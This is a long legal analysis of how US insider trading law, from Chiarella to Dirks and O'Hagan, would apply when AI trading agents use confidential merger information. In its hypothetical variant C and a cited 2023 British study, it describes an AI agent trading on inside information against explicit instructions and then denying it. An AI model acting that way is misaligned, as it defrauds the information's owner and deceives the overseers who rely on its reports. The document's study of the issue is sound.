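# Insider Trading by AI Agents: Who Owes the Duty Under US Law

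## Insider trading law and an AI agent that serves two principals

Insider trading is buying or selling shares or other securities while having important information that the rest of the market lacks. Not all of it is illegal. US federal law treats insider trading as a kind of fraud, and a trader does not commit fraud simply by knowing more than the person on the other side of the trade. The trader commits fraud by lying, or by keeping silent toward someone entitled to the truth because of a relationship of trust. Courts have worked out who stands in such a relationship over some sixty years of cases about company directors, lawyers, printers, and their friends and relatives.

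An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions, such as placing orders for shares, without a person approving each one. The person or firm for whom an agent acts is its principal, and one AI agent can have several. It may therefore obtain confidential information while working for one principal and then trade for another. That trade is fraud only if someone owed a duty and broke it. The duty might fall on the agent itself, if software can owe a duty at all; on the deployer, the firm or person that puts the agent to work and sets its task, data access and permissions; or on the developer, the company that builds the model or the agent software and sometimes hosts it for deployers.

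### Why knowing more is not a crime

No federal statute defines insider trading. The ban grew out of Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which outlaws any "manipulative or deceptive device" connected with buying or selling securities. The section operates through rules made by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the most important of which is Rule 10b-5, adopted in 1942. The rule bars "any person" from "directly or indirectly" carrying out a scheme to defraud, making an untrue or misleading statement of a material fact, or engaging in any practice that works as a fraud or deceit on someone else.

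Neither Section 10(b) nor Rule 10b-5 mentions inside information. Congress has since referred to the ban as existing law, for instance in a 2012 law under which its members are not exempt, but that law does not define the offense either. In a note to its later Rule 10b5-1, in the 2013 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the SEC states that judicial opinions define the law of insider trading, except on the one point the rule settles.

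The judges had to decide whether silence can be fraud. Rule 10b-5 plainly covers a buyer who tells a shareholder that no takeover is coming when he knows one is. But people who trade on secrets rarely say anything. They send an order to an exchange and trade with a stranger. Under the common law, the rules that judges built up case by case, silence is fraud only when the silent party has a duty to speak, and that duty comes from a relationship of trust between the two parties.

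In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a printer who had bought shares based on takeover plans he pieced together from his customers' documents. The trial judge had let the jury convict if the printer used material nonpublic information while knowing that other traders did not have it, which amounted to a general ban on trading with better information. The appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that the securities laws entitle investors to equal access to the information they need, but it would have limited the ban to people who regularly receive material nonpublic information.

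The Supreme Court disagreed. Section 10(b) is a catchall, but it covers only fraud, and not every unfair advantage is fraud. A duty owed to the whole market would also depart from the settled idea that duties arise between particular parties, and the Court wanted clear evidence that Congress intended so large a change. It found evidence against that intent in two practices Congress had allowed. A company planning a takeover may buy up to 5% of the target's stock before disclosing its plan, although the sellers would surely ask for more if they knew. Specialists, the dealers who ran the market in particular stocks on an exchange, could trade for themselves while seeing their customers' orders.

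Chief Justice Burger also made a policy argument in his dissent. He would have upheld the printer's conviction, but he accepted that a trader should normally be free to keep quiet, because this rewards hard work, careful analysis and good forecasting. He wanted an exception for information that the trader had obtained unlawfully. Justice Blackmun would have gone further and barred anyone with access to confidential material information that others could not legally obtain from exploiting it in the market. The majority rejected Blackmun's test, partly because it doubted that such a loose standard gave defendants fair notice.

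Eisenberg (2017), in *Insider Trading Law After Salman*, describes the equal-access theory as one the Court rejected long ago, and the Court has not returned to it. *Salman v. United States* (2016), one of its more recent decisions on insider trading, again concerned a ban on trading by people who have a duty not to exploit inside information. Had Blackmun's test prevailed, an AI agent that traded on a secret would be a much easier case, since the government could prove most of it by showing access and a trade. Under the majority's rule, the government has to identify a relationship and someone who betrayed it, which is hard when software stands between the people involved.

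### The elements of the offense

Michael, Griswold and colleagues, in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a memorandum by lawyers at the firm Skadden, break the federal offense into five elements:

1. A purchase or sale of securities. An investor who learns a secret and decides to keep the shares that she already owns has generally done nothing wrong.
2. Material nonpublic information, or MNPI: information that has not reached the public and that a reasonable investor would consider important.
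3. A trade "on the basis of" that information. Courts disagree over whether the trader must have used the information or only known it.
4. A breach of a fiduciary duty, which is the duty of someone who must put another's interests before his own, or of a similar duty of trust or confidence.
5. Scienter, the intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness about it.

All five must be present. The same facts can lead to both an SEC civil case and a criminal prosecution, but the prosecution requires a willful violation. Prosecutors indicted the printer some months after he agreed with the SEC to give back his profits of slightly more than $30,000.

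The fourth element separates insider trading from ordinary research, for both people and software. Analysts have long built up a view of a company from many small pieces of information, such as public filings, industry data, card-spending figures, and satellite images of parking lots. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. Michael and colleagues note that language models can do the same with far larger collections of data. An agent that correctly guesses at a takeover this way has a large advantage over the people who sell to it, but the trade is lawful if no single piece of information was both material and nonpublic and no promise restricted how the information could be used.

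Courts recognize two main ways to breach the duty. Under the classical theory, an insider commits fraud by trading the company's own securities on MNPI in breach of a duty to its shareholders. FindLaw's *The Return of Insider Trading* traces this theory to Supreme Court decisions. Under the misappropriation theory, which the Court accepted in 1997, a person commits fraud by secretly trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, the person or firm it belongs to. Open Casebook's *United States v. O'Hagan* (2024) sums this up as a form of theft.

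### What trading agents now do

On May 27, 2026, the retail broker Robinhood began letting customers trade through AI agents. Customers connect their own agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems use outside services (Robinhood, 2026). The agent trades from a separate account that holds only the money the customer puts there, and at launch it could trade only shares. The customer is notified of each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time, but the agent may place orders without the customer's input on each one. Robinhood had about 27 million funded customers, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026).

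Customers have adopted these accounts quickly, though adopters are still a small fraction of that base. Robinhood (2026) reported that by late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. The company also announced agents built into its own app, which need the customer's approval for each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that users can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models.

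Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* makes the customer responsible for every trade the agent places, and the company disclaims any control or supervision of the outside agents that customers connect. The overview lists ChatGPT, Claude and Grok among the products customers can connect. Because these are general assistants rather than trading programs, the same assistant could summarize a confidential memo for a person's employer and later place that person's trades.

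Experiments can partly show whether such an agent would make good use of a secret. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave private signals to teams of three AI traders and let them trade in 1,772 small prediction markets, where a security pays 1 or 0 depending on the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the traders act on what they privately know, the price should move toward the right answer. In the median market, the price implied a probability of 0.91 for the correct outcome. The median was close to 1 in the two simpler setups and 0.5, no better than a coin toss, in the hardest, where each trader had to reason at length about what the others knew. Because the agents were set up to trade on their signals, the experiment tested only their ability to use private information, not how often an agent would use information it had been told to leave alone.

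In July 2026 Michael and colleagues wrote that no reported case had yet addressed insider trading by or through an AI model. They expect the existing framework to be adequate, because the SEC need not show that a model had a guilty mind if it can show that people designed, deployed or supervised the model while they knew, or avoided knowing, that it could misuse MNPI. Lawyers from Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog about Robinhood's launch, are less confident. They think that intent becomes harder to establish when no individual formed it, and that the developer, platform and user may each try to blame the others. Robinhood's terms can divide losses between the broker and its customer, but they do not limit whom the government may sue.

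### A merger at $50 a share

Suppose a bank advises one company, the bidder, on a secret plan to buy another, the target, in a cash merger at $50 a share. The target's shares trade at $35. The bank deploys an AI agent that reads the bidder's confidential papers and helps prepare the offer. The same agent manages a trading account for a fund. Before the bidder announces the merger, the agent buys 20,000 target shares for the fund at $35 each, or $700,000 in total. After the announcement, the price jumps to $48, short of $50 because the deal will take time to close and might fail. The agent sells the shares for $960,000, a profit of $13 a share, or $260,000.

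Two of the five elements are clearly met. The fund's account bought and sold securities, and a secret offer at 43% above the market price is material nonpublic information under any definition. The other three depend on who counts as the trader, what that person or firm knew, and to whom it owed a duty.

The duty is harder to find than it may seem because the secret came from the bidder. The people who sold at $35 were strangers to the bidder, the bank and the fund, and the bidder itself could have bought some of their shares without disclosing its plan. If anyone was deceived, it was most likely the bidder, whose confidential plan made money for somebody else. The form of the deal also matters, because this is a merger and not a tender offer, in which a bidder invites shareholders to sell their shares directly to it. The SEC has a separate rule for tender offers, Rule 14e-3, and the SEC's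 *High Court Upholds "Misappropriation" Theory of Insider Trading* (1997) records a conviction under it.

In variant A, one bank advises the bidder and manages the fund, and it has given a single agent access to both the deal files and the fund's account. No employee tells the agent to use the merger plan. The bank promised the bidder confidentiality and also placed the trade. Michael and colleagues warn of a similar risk, which they call cross-deal contamination. Agents store documents from several active matters in one shared knowledge base and may then retrieve one client's secrets while working for another.

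In variant B, the bank and the fund's manager are unrelated customers of the same developer, which hosts the agent for both. Neither knows that the other uses it. The agent's memory should start empty for each customer, but it carries over, and what the agent learned from the bank's files shapes its orders for the fund. The bank knew about the merger but never traded, while the fund traded without anyone who works for it having heard of the merger. The bank's information and the fund's trades are connected only through the developer's system, and the developer neither advised on the deal nor owned the shares.

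In variant C, the bank has explicitly told the agent not to trade on anything it learns from the deal. The agent buys the shares anyway, through an account for which no human picks investments or reviews orders before they go out. Michael and colleagues cite a 2023 British study in which an AI bot reportedly ignored an instruction not to trade on certain information, because it judged doing nothing riskier than insider trading, and then denied what it had done. They allow that newer models may be less likely to behave this way. If a newer model did, the bank could produce a written order forbidding the trade that earned the $260,000.

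## Whether an AI agent can itself owe a duty

In the bank example, the AI agent is the one thing that both read the bidder's merger plan and ordered the target's shares. If the agent itself could owe a duty of confidence, its purchase would look like an ordinary breach. The standard legal view is that it cannot, for these reasons:

1. Rule 10b-5 applies to a "person".
2. The Securities Exchange Act defines a person as a human being, a company or a government body, and software is none of these.
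3. The duty that insider trading law requires comes from a relationship of trust, such as the one between an agent in law and a principal, and only persons can enter into it.
4. Agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

Under current American law, an AI agent therefore owes no duty, and its trade is fraud only if a person behind it breached one. Some steps in this reasoning are weaker than others, and several scholars want to change the law behind them.

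### What counts as a person

Rule 10b-5 uses the Exchange Act's definitions. Section 3(a)(9) of the Act defines a person as a natural person (a human being), a company, a government, or a government's subdivision, agency or instrumentality. The Act uses the definition of "company" in the Investment Company Act of 1940, which includes partnerships, trusts, funds, and any organized group of persons, incorporated or not. The SEC can therefore charge a fund that has no corporate charter. A program with no members, such as an AI agent, does not fit any of these categories.

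A court might still read "person" to include software, since the Act's definitions apply only "unless the context otherwise requires". But in *Chiarella* the Supreme Court would not create a duty to the whole market without clear evidence that Congress wanted one, and making software a defendant would be at least as large a change. Courts also have little need to do so, because the rule covers anyone who acts "directly or indirectly", which includes a human who trades through a program. The rule would leave a gap only if no person behind the program did anything wrong, as the bank would argue in variant C, where the agent traded against its instructions.

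Practice so far is consistent with the definition. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) finds that no legal system has yet given personhood to an AI system. It cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's false statements. The tribunal called Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity "remarkable". When California sued in November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models, it sued the organization behind them, not a model.

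### Why agency law treats a program as a tool

The Restatement (Third) of Agency is a summary of the common law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It does not bind courts, but they rely on it heavily. Section 1.01 defines agency as the fiduciary relationship that arises when one person agrees that another will act on his behalf and under his control, and the other consents. An agent in law therefore owes loyalty without any separate promise. Under section 8.05, that duty bars the agent from using the principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes or anyone else's. If the bank's software were an agent in law, it would plainly violate this duty by buying the target's shares for the fund.

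Section 1.04 rules that out. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* lists the four kinds of person the section recognizes: individuals, organizations with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations, governmental bodies, and any other entity with that capacity. The last category is open-ended, but software does not qualify because no law has given it that capacity. An ordinary trust does not qualify either, although it is a company, and so a person, under the Exchange Act. An AI agent would need to qualify separately as a person the SEC can charge and as a person who can owe an agent's duty.

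Deborah DeMott, the Duke law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. An employer can sometimes escape liability when an employee goes off on a "frolic" of his own. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* concludes that a user has no such defense when a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, because the program is only equipment. This conclusion matters for variant C. DeMott finds the same approach in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that almost every state has adopted, and in its federal counterpart. Both statutes use "electronic agent" for a program that acts without human review, and neither treats the program as a person.

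Powell, who wrote as a Duke law student, objects that the Restatement's drafters had simpler programs in mind. The official comment classifies programs as instruments only "at present", and the article behind that comment describes a machine that merely responds to its programming. A modern system can plan in surroundings its makers did not foresee. Powell concludes that the law should recognize such a system as a person because it is autonomous.

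This is a reasonable argument for changing the law, but it does not show that the law already covers AI agents. The article that the drafters cited says a machine cannot be an agent because it owes no duties, has no will of its own, cannot be sued, and has no interests. Better engineering might give a machine a will of its own, and perhaps one day interests, but only a legislature or a court can impose duties on it or allow it to be sued. The Restatement does not base personhood on intelligence or independence anyway, so a shell company with no employees is a person and a dog that makes its own choices is not.

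The third step of the standard argument has a different weakness, because agency is only one source of a duty of confidence. A person can also take on the duty by promising to keep a secret, without becoming anyone's agent. So showing that software cannot legally be an agent does not quite prove that it cannot owe confidentiality. This weakness is small, because a promise binds only someone with the capacity to make it. If an AI agent replies "I will keep this confidential" when it receives the merger plan, the reply may bind the bank, but it does not bind the software.

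### Treating software as an agent anyway

The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White make the fullest case for the opposite view in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They think the law recognizes entities because doing so is useful, and need not first settle what those entities really are. They consider it justified to say that a program wants or believes something if this is regularly the best way to explain and predict what it does. Agency law gives their view some support because it requires little of an agent. For example, a minor who cannot bind himself by contract can still bind an adult for whom he acts. If software counted as an agent, courts could apply the familiar rules on authority and on when an agent's knowledge is attributed to its principal. Chopra and White also argue for eventual legal personality, partly because a capable enough system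 could adjust its behavior to the law.

Under this reform, the software would owe its principal loyalty, but Rule 10b-5 would still apply only to a person, so the SEC could not charge the software without a second change in the law. The reform might also help the bank, which cannot blame a tool it uses but could argue in variant C that a disobedient agent had acted outside the scope of its work. The bidder could then have a weaker claim against the bank, the only party able to pay.

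Other scholars see agency as a matter of degree, since systems differ in how long they can work without supervision and how freely they choose their methods. The law professor Lawrence Solum argued in 1992 that legal personhood also comes in degrees, as a bundle of rights and duties that varies with the entity. This view suits doctrines that courts can apply piece by piece. A judge could, for example, apply the rules on an agent's authority to software without applying the rules on loyalty. But the view fits insider trading badly, because the agent either owed a duty when it bought the 20,000 shares or did not. A trader who must guess how autonomous his software is also has little warning of what the law forbids, a problem that worried the *Chiarella* majority too.

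A third group uses agency law without applying it to the software. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, combines it with the economic theory of principal-agent problems, which explains what goes wrong when people delegate work to others who know more than they do. This helps describe the bank's difficulties, since the bank cannot easily see what the agent has kept in memory or why it chose a trade, and the agent serves a client whose interests conflict with the bidder's. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

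Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, likewise reject applying agency law directly to software. They use it instead to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet. Ordinary engineering can already meet some of these goals, since the interfaces through which an agent reaches other systems can restrict its actions. They find that computer science has no equivalent of the fiduciary rules on loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to train systems to follow those rules. An agent trained this way might well not have bought the target's shares. If it had bought them anyway, it would have missed a design goal, which is not grounds for a fraud case.

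More than forty scholars of law, computer science and related fields attended a workshop at Cambridge in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), the participants overwhelmingly agreed that AI chatbots meet the conditions that traditionally justify fiduciary duties. This supports taking the fiduciary comparison literally, but it leaves open who should bear the duties. The same conditions support making a chatbot's developers and providers, who are already legal persons, the fiduciaries of its users.

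### Companies that run on software

An AI agent might also gain legal personhood through an organization. In June 2023, in *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, a federal court in California held that something close to a software-run organization was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, conducts its business through programs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and its token holders vote on decisions. Ooki DAO controlled a protocol through which retail customers traded commodities with borrowed money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, sued the DAO itself in September 2022. Judge William Orrick accepted delivery of the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. In the June 2023 ruling, he fined the DAO $643,542 and ordered its website shut down.

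The decision offers only limited support for treating an AI agent as a defendant. Nobody appeared for the DAO, so the court ruled by default, although outside groups had filed briefs on how to serve and sue such a body. More importantly, the commission described the DAO as an unincorporated association of the token holders who voted, and the commodities statute defines "person" to include associations. The legal person in the case was therefore a group of human beings who used software. The Exchange Act would probably lead to the same result, since it covers an organized group of persons, but that coverage would not extend to a single AI agent that has no members.

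Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that existing company law allows a program to control a legal person that has no owners. Someone forms a limited liability company, adopts an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever the program determines, and then withdraws as its only member. It is disputed whether a state would let such a company survive. Under a model statute that a number of states have adopted, a company with no members for 90 days dissolves unless someone joins, and Bayern's argument works only if the operating agreement can override such rules. Powell, who favors the idea, concedes that legislatures could end it by amending their statutes.

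If such a company could exist, the SEC could charge it in variant C. Suppose the bank had hired the company to help prepare the offer, and the company had then bought the target's shares with its own money. The company is a person under both the Exchange Act and the Restatement. It became the bank's legal agent when it took the work, and it breached its duty of loyalty when it traded for itself. But if the bank never dealt with the company, and the bank's own software sent orders through the company's account, then the company promised nothing to anyone, and the SEC would again have to find the breach elsewhere.

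Punishing such a company would also be hard. Suppose it had started with only the $700,000 it spent on the shares, so that it holds $960,000 after the sale. Once it gives back the $260,000 profit, it has $700,000 left, but a court may add a civil penalty of up to three times the profit, or $780,000. It is also unclear what the fine would achieve. According to Blycha and colleagues, a sanction on an ordinary corporation works because the people who run it can lose their jobs or face liability themselves. A company run entirely by a program has no such people. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, has warned that algorithms could use such companies to operate beyond the effective reach of regulators.

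### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose making AI agents "legal actors", a new category that would owe duties directly, without a company or legal personhood. The law would recognize that an agent takes actions of its own and would judge those actions against duties imposed on the agent. Legal persons have both rights and duties, but the law can separate the two. It already protects human remains and people in comas without expecting them to obey it, so in principle it can also expect obedience from something it does not protect. O'Keefe and colleagues find only one historical example of duties without rights, the law of slavery, and they reject it as a model.

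Their case for the category rests on what AI agents can do. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, they write, but if a knife could sense that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to. Current AI systems can read laws and reason about them, at least to a degree. They also make a fairness argument that applies well to the bank. A human analyst who bought the target's shares would have broken a duty, so if software has no duties, a firm that replaces its analysts with software also removes a layer of legal obligation.

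For insider trading, a legislature would first have to specify what the agent owes and to whom. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which laws AI agents should have to follow, beyond core parts of constitutional and criminal law. But their general principle that an AI agent should be loyal to its principals only within the law does settle the conflict between the two clients. While working for the fund, the agent would have to refuse to use the bidder's plan, however profitable the trade. In variant A, the agent would breach its duty by making the purchase.

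Proving the breach would require a way to establish what the agent knew. One suggested rule is that an AI system "knows" whatever information someone feeds into it while it is running. Under that rule, the agent clearly knew of the merger in variants A and C. Variant B is harder, because the agent received the plan while working for the bank and later traded for a different customer. Another suggestion is to drop the mental element for AI agents altogether, as in an offense of making false statements to obtain property. That works for false statements because they are harmful whatever the speaker was thinking, but buying shares is ordinary business. Only the secret and the duty distinguish the agent's order for 20,000 shares from any other order that day, so a version of the offense for AI agents would still need some test of what the agent knew.

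The enforcement that O'Keefe and colleagues describe falls almost entirely on people. The law could require whoever develops, possesses, deploys or uses an agent to keep it law-abiding. If the agent then broke the law, those people could owe damages or civil penalties, in some cases even if nobody was harmed. For the riskiest uses, above all in government, the state would test agents before allowing them to operate. Courts could also cancel the legal effect of what a lawless agent does, for example by letting a person it tricked into a contract withdraw. Canceling trades is less promising because the people who sold at $35 were strangers on an exchange, and returning their shares would reward them for a fraud on the bidder. A more practical approach would be for brokers to refuse orders from any agent without proof that it passed a legal compliance test, much as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest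 that government AI agents might refuse to deal with unverified ones.

Penalties in this scheme do not have to hurt the agent, and it is hard to see how they could, since an AI agent has no body to imprison and no money of its own. Blycha and colleagues add that a penalty imposed after the event has no demonstrated effect on what the agent does next. *Law-Following AI* answers that designers can build obedience in, so the threat of punishment matters less. That depends on the engineering, and Lawfare reports that developers do not yet know how to make AI systems reliably do even what their principals intend. In variant C, the agent traded despite an explicit order not to, and a statute with the same content might not have stopped it either.

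Participants at the Cambridge workshop raised two objections to the idea of a legal actor. Some thought it would draw attention away from the companies that build AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues had anticipated this objection, replying that developers and users would remain responsible and would also have to make sure that their agents follow the law. Others thought that duties without any rights were unworkable, because a fair hearing might require rights to a lawyer, an appeal, and certain defenses. The workshop's report, which O'Keefe helped to write, accepts this point but maintains that AI agents would need far fewer rights than most legal persons have.

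Some legal categories fall between person and thing. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares the proposal to Spain's entities without legal personality, such as the undivided estate of someone who has died, on which Spanish law imposes tax obligations. But an estate like that has heirs with a reason to defend it. If the SEC charged only the agent in variant C, the bank would gain by agreeing that the agent had disobeyed its orders, and the developer would gain by agreeing that the bank had set the agent up badly. Nobody in court would have a reason to argue that the agent had done nothing wrong.

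## Duty to the company's shareholders, and liability for tips

Software cannot owe a duty, so the SEC has to find a person who did. Under the classical theory, that person must be an insider of the company whose shares are traded. The theory does not cover the bank's purchase of the target's shares, because the bank worked for the bidder, but it would if the target had hired the bank. In variant B, one firm had the secret and another traded, so the government would also have to rely on the law of tipping. Liability for a tip depends on whether the person who disclosed the secret gained something by doing so, and an AI agent gains nothing by leaking a secret.

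### Disclose or abstain

On November 25, 1959, the directors of Curtiss-Wright, an engine maker, cut the quarterly dividend from 62.5 cents a share to 37.5 cents. A typing problem delayed the telegram to the New York Stock Exchange, and the news did not reach the Dow Jones ticker until 11:48 a.m. During a break in the meeting, a director named Cowdin, who also worked for the brokerage Cady, Roberts & Co., telephoned the brokerage and left a message about the cut for Robert Gintel, a partner. Gintel sold 7,000 shares at 11:15 and 11:18, mostly for customers whose accounts he managed, at just over $40 a share. The stock closed below $35.

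The case led to the SEC's *In the Matter of Cady, Roberts & Co* (1961), the source of the rule known as "disclose or abstain". The commission held that an insider must disclose the important facts before trading, and must not trade if he cannot properly disclose them. It based this duty on a relationship that gives access to information meant only for a corporate purpose, and on the unfairness of using that information against people who do not have it. Gintel was not an insider of Curtiss-Wright, but the commission reasoned that if Cowdin could not sell, neither could the colleague he had told. It also rejected the defense that insiders owe nothing to buyers, who are not yet shareholders, so the rule covers selling on bad news as well as buying on good news.

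The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, adopted the rule in *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co.* (1968). Texas Gulf Sulphur had finished an exploratory drill hole near Timmins, Ontario, in November 1963. The core was so rich in copper and zinc that the company's experts had never heard of a comparable first hole. The president ordered silence while the company bought the surrounding land, and the crew concealed the hole and drilled a barren one nearby. Over the next four months, a group of insiders and people they had reportedly tipped increased their holdings from 1,135 shares to 8,235 shares and 12,300 calls (options to buy shares). The stock rose from about $17 when drilling began to $58 by May 1964.

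The trial judge had found that the results were not material until April 9, 1964, after further drilling. The appeals court disagreed and held that the insiders who bought from November onward had broken the law, as had a geologist who passed the news to others. It also ruled against Coates, a director who had waited for the announcement before buying. The company began reading its statement to reporters at 10:00 a.m. on April 16. Coates left the press conference and, shortly before 10:20, ordered 2,000 shares from his son-in-law, a broker. The news did not appear on the Dow Jones ticker until 10:54. An AI agent with access to a company's draft announcements could easily make the same mistake of trading before the news has spread, since it can place an order within seconds of the start of an announcement.

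The court said the duty binds "anyone in possession of material inside information" (quoted in Manabat, *Artificial Insider*). The U.S. Supreme Court rejected any such general duty in *Chiarella*. Chiarella, a printer, had received no confidential information from the target companies and had no earlier dealings with their shareholders, so the Court called him "a complete stranger" to the people who sold to him.

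The prosecutors also argued that Chiarella had defrauded the companies making the bids. The Court refused to consider this theory because the jury had not considered it. In a separate opinion, Justice Stevens agreed that Chiarella had no duty to disclose to the sellers, but thought he plainly owed a duty of silence to his employer and its customers. The Court accepted a theory based on this kind of duty seventeen years later, in *O'Hagan*.

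### When an outsider becomes an insider

Under footnote 14 of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983), outsiders such as underwriters, accountants, lawyers and consultants may become fiduciaries of a company's shareholders when they receive information while working for the company. Courts call them temporary insiders. Besides having access to the information, the outsider must have entered a "special confidential relationship in the conduct of the business" and received the information solely for the company's purposes. The company must also expect him to keep it secret, and the relationship must at least imply that he will.

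Davis, in *The Misconceived Personal-Benefit Requirement of Insider Trading Law*, uses *United States v. Kosinski* (2020) as an example of a temporary insider. Regado, a drug company, hired a doctor to run one site of a clinical trial. He promised to keep its information in strict confidence and to report any holding of its stock above $50,000. He bought about $250,000 worth without reporting it, sold all of it the day after he learned that patients had suffered allergic reactions, and bet against the stock after one of them died. The Second Circuit found that he was a temporary insider because he held a responsible position, needed the company's secrets to do his work, and had promised confidentiality. His contract did not expressly forbid trading, but the court thought the reporting duty implied a ban.

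No court has decided whether a firm that supplies or deploys an AI agent inside a company becomes a temporary insider of that company. The easiest case is a consulting firm that uses its own agent to prepare a client's accounts or negotiate the client's sale. The firm agreed to do confidential work and received the information for that purpose, so footnote 14 covers it just as it would if the firm's employees had read the information.

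A supplier that only licenses software for the company to run on its own computers is at the other extreme. The company never reveals its secrets to the supplier, so a confidential relationship would have nothing to cover.

Hosted agents are a harder case. The company's documents pass through the supplier's servers, usually under a contract that promises confidentiality, so the supplier seems to meet the condition about secrecy. But renting out a general-purpose service probably does not count as taking part in the conduct of the customer's business. A company that stores its papers in a warehouse does not normally make the warehouse owner a fiduciary of its shareholders. The supplier could argue that it sells computing and that the customer does the work with it. That argument is less convincing if the supplier's staff build the agent around the company's finances, choose which files it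 reads and check its output, because they are then doing much of what the consultants in footnote 14 do.

Even a supplier that becomes a temporary insider breaks no law by holding the information; it would have to trade or pass the information on improperly. The simplest violation would not involve an AI acting autonomously. For example, an engineer at the supplier could read a customer's logs and buy the customer's shares.

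### Why it matters which side hired the bank

The classical theory fails in all three variants of the original example because the bank served the bidder, while the people who sold at $35 were the target's shareholders. Like Chiarella, the bank owed a duty to one company and traded in the shares of another.

The result would probably be the same even if the target had given the bank confidential information during the merger talks. In *Dirks* the Court discussed *Walton v. Morgan Stanley* (1980), in which an investment bank investigated a possible takeover target for a client and received confidential figures from it. The client dropped the plan, and the bank then allegedly traded the target's stock on what it had learned. The appeals court assumed that the bank knew the figures were confidential, but it found no fiduciary relationship because the bank and the target had bargained at arm's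 length.

Suppose that the target had hired the bank to negotiate the sale, and that the agent learned of the $50 price from the target's files. The bank would be a temporary insider of the target and would owe the target's shareholders a duty. Because it could not reveal the merger, it would have to abstain from trading. When the agent bought 20,000 shares for the fund, the bank would have been buying from shareholders without telling them what it was bound to disclose. The government could then establish a duty, but it would still have to prove that the bank knew of the merger in the sense the law requires and that the agent's order counts as the bank's own.

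The sellers lose the same amount and have the same information in both cases. Davis considers the classical theory far too narrow for this reason. He also considers it unnecessary, since an insider who trades on his company's secrets betrays the company as well as its shareholders. On that view, the case against the target's bank could rest on the duty to the target or the duty to its shareholders, while the case against the bidder's bank has to rest on the duty to the bidder.

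### Passing a secret from one client to another

*The Law of Insider Trading* (Bondi and Wheatley, 2023) points out that the person who breaches a duty need not be the person who trades. An insider, the tipper, may pass information to someone else, the tippee, who trades on it. An AI agent with two clients can similarly carry information between them, although in variant B neither client knew this was happening.

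The law of tipping comes from a case that began in 1973, when Ronald Secrist, a former officer of the insurer Equity Funding of America, told the analyst Raymond Dirks that the company had vastly overstated its assets. Dirks interviewed employees, who confirmed it, and urged the *Wall Street Journal* to publish the story. He also discussed his findings openly with clients, and five investment advisers sold more than $16 million of the company's securities. The stock fell from $26 to under $15 in two weeks, and the fraud turned out to be real. The SEC nonetheless censured Dirks, on the theory that anyone who knowingly receives inside information from an insider takes on the insider's duty.

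The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that a tippee takes on a duty only if the insider breached his own duty by disclosing the information and the tippee knows, or has reason to know, of the breach. The insider breaches his duty only if he personally benefits from the disclosure. Secrist and the employees wanted to expose a fraud and received nothing for it, so they breached no duty and Dirks took on none.

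*Dirks* concerned a duty to shareholders, whereas a leak in variant B would breach a duty to the bidder, the source of the information. In *Salman* the Supreme Court assumed that the same test applies to both kinds of duty, because neither side disputed it.

The first requirement is a breach by a tipper, and in variant B it is hard to say who the tipper is. The bank gave the merger papers to the agent to work on the bidder's offer, which is a proper purpose, just as a lawyer may give a client's papers to an assistant. The information later reached the fund's orders through the memory of a system that the developer runs. The software owes no duty, so it cannot breach one. The possible tippers are therefore the developer, if it owed a duty, and the bank, if it knew that the agent's memory carried over between customers and used the agent anyway.

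*SEC v. Obus* (2012) shows what such a person would have to understand. Thomas Strickland worked at GE Capital on a loan to finance the purchase of a company called SunSource. The SEC alleged that he told a college friend at a hedge fund about the deal, that the friend told his boss, Nelson Obus, and that the fund then bought SunSource shares. The Second Circuit held that a tipper is liable only if he discloses the information intentionally or recklessly. He must also know, or recklessly ignore, that the information is material and nonpublic and that passing it on breaches his duty, although he does not need to understand the legal details. The court sent the case to trial, and in 2014 a jury cleared all three men.

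The *Obus* court contrasted two commuters who discuss a confidential deal too loudly on a train. A stranger overhears the first and trades, and that commuter has been careless at most. The second knows that an acquaintance who actively trades shares is sitting nearby and talks anyway, which may be reckless. A developer whose system leaks one customer's files to another because of an unnoticed bug resembles the first commuter. A developer that has seen such leaks before, knows that some customers run trading funds, and leaves the system running is more like the second.

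### Whose benefit counts

The Court in *Dirks* based its test on objective facts so that judges would not have to determine what the tipper was thinking. A tipper may receive money, or a better reputation that will lead to future earnings. His relationship with the tippee may suggest an exchange of favors or an intention to benefit that person. He may also make a gift of the information to a relative or friend who trades. An objective test is convenient when a program discloses the secret. But the benefit has to go to the tipper, and a program has no income, career or friends, so any benefit must belong to a person behind it.

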